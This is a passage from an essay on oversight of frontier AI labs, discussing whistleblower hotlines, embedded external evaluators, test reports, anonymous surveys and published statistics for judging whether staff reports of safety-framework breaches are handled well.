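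OpenAI has a narrower scheme. Its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce as pilot assessors. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that many safety researchers think the scheme falls far short of the "employee level" access that chief executive Sam Altman had promised.

A hotline and evaluators are most useful together when they catch different breaches. Suppose a hotline would catch 20% of serious breaches and evaluators 30%. Together they would catch 50% if they never found the same breach, but only 30% if the evaluators found every breach the hotline did. A lab could move closer to 50% by letting staff send reports about the safety framework directly to the evaluators. This might also protect staff who report problems by making them harder to identify. If five employees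 and six evaluators had all seen a failed test, a random guess at who reported it would be right one time in 11.

### How to test a lab's channel

Directors could start with invented reports like the ones Soltes sent to companies. One might allege that a fictional team left a failed test out of a risk report. The directors would record how long each report took to reach someone who understood the claim and had no part in the decision. A few trials can reveal a broken channel but can't show that one is reliable. If ten out of ten succeed, the true failure rate could still be as high as 26%, and if 30 out of 30 succeed, it could still be nearly 10%.

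An anonymous survey would let a lab estimate what share of the staff who see a possible breach report it, which a count of reports alone can't show. The lab could ask staff whether they had seen a possible breach in the past year and, if so, whether they had reported it. If 40 people had seen one and ten had reported it, the reporting rate would be 25%. On a small team, even an anonymous answer can identify someone, so the lab might use the Bangladesh method and record one answer in five as "yes" regardless of what the person said. These automatic answers make the estimate less precise. If 24% of 200 recorded answers were "yes", the best estimate would be that 5% of staff had seen a possible breach, but the true share could be anywhere from zero to about 12%.

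The wording would also need care, and preferably an outsider's approval. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) criticized a survey that Anthropic had used in its February risk report for its sample size, its framing, and how finely its questions distinguished between answers.

Published counts would let outsiders track a lab's hotline over time. AIWI suggests publishing the number of reports, the share that are anonymous, the rate of retaliation and reporters' satisfaction with the process. No frontier lab appears to have published such figures regularly. The closest is Anthropic's 2025 statement to METR that it had received no reports about sabotage risks. If the expected number of reports on that narrow subject were 0.3, there would be a 74% chance of receiving none, so we can infer very little from the zero. Anthropic has also promised to monitor its channel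 and have it reviewed internally and externally, which should produce better data if it publishes the results. Koch told Transformer that an AI company he declined to name had sent AIWI a cease-and-desist letter over its campaign for publication.

An independent reviewer could also re-examine closed cases. A large retailer would have to sample them, but a lab with three or four safety reports a year could have the reviewer read every one. The reviewer would need the technical skill to judge the complaint, clearance to see the evidence and no shares in the company. Embedded evaluators could meet all three conditions. The reviewer should also be able to speak to the person who made the report.

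Finally, a lab could check whether anyone had warned it before each incident. In a letter to Anthropic, the office of Rep. Casar, a member of Congress, asks this about three security incidents involving the company's models and complains that Anthropic has not fully answered. If staff had warned a lab about two of its last ten incidents, the best estimate would be that internal warnings precede 20% of incidents, with a plausible range of 3% to 56%. The lab could then ask people close to the other eight incidents what they had known, and find out what happened to the two warnings it received.
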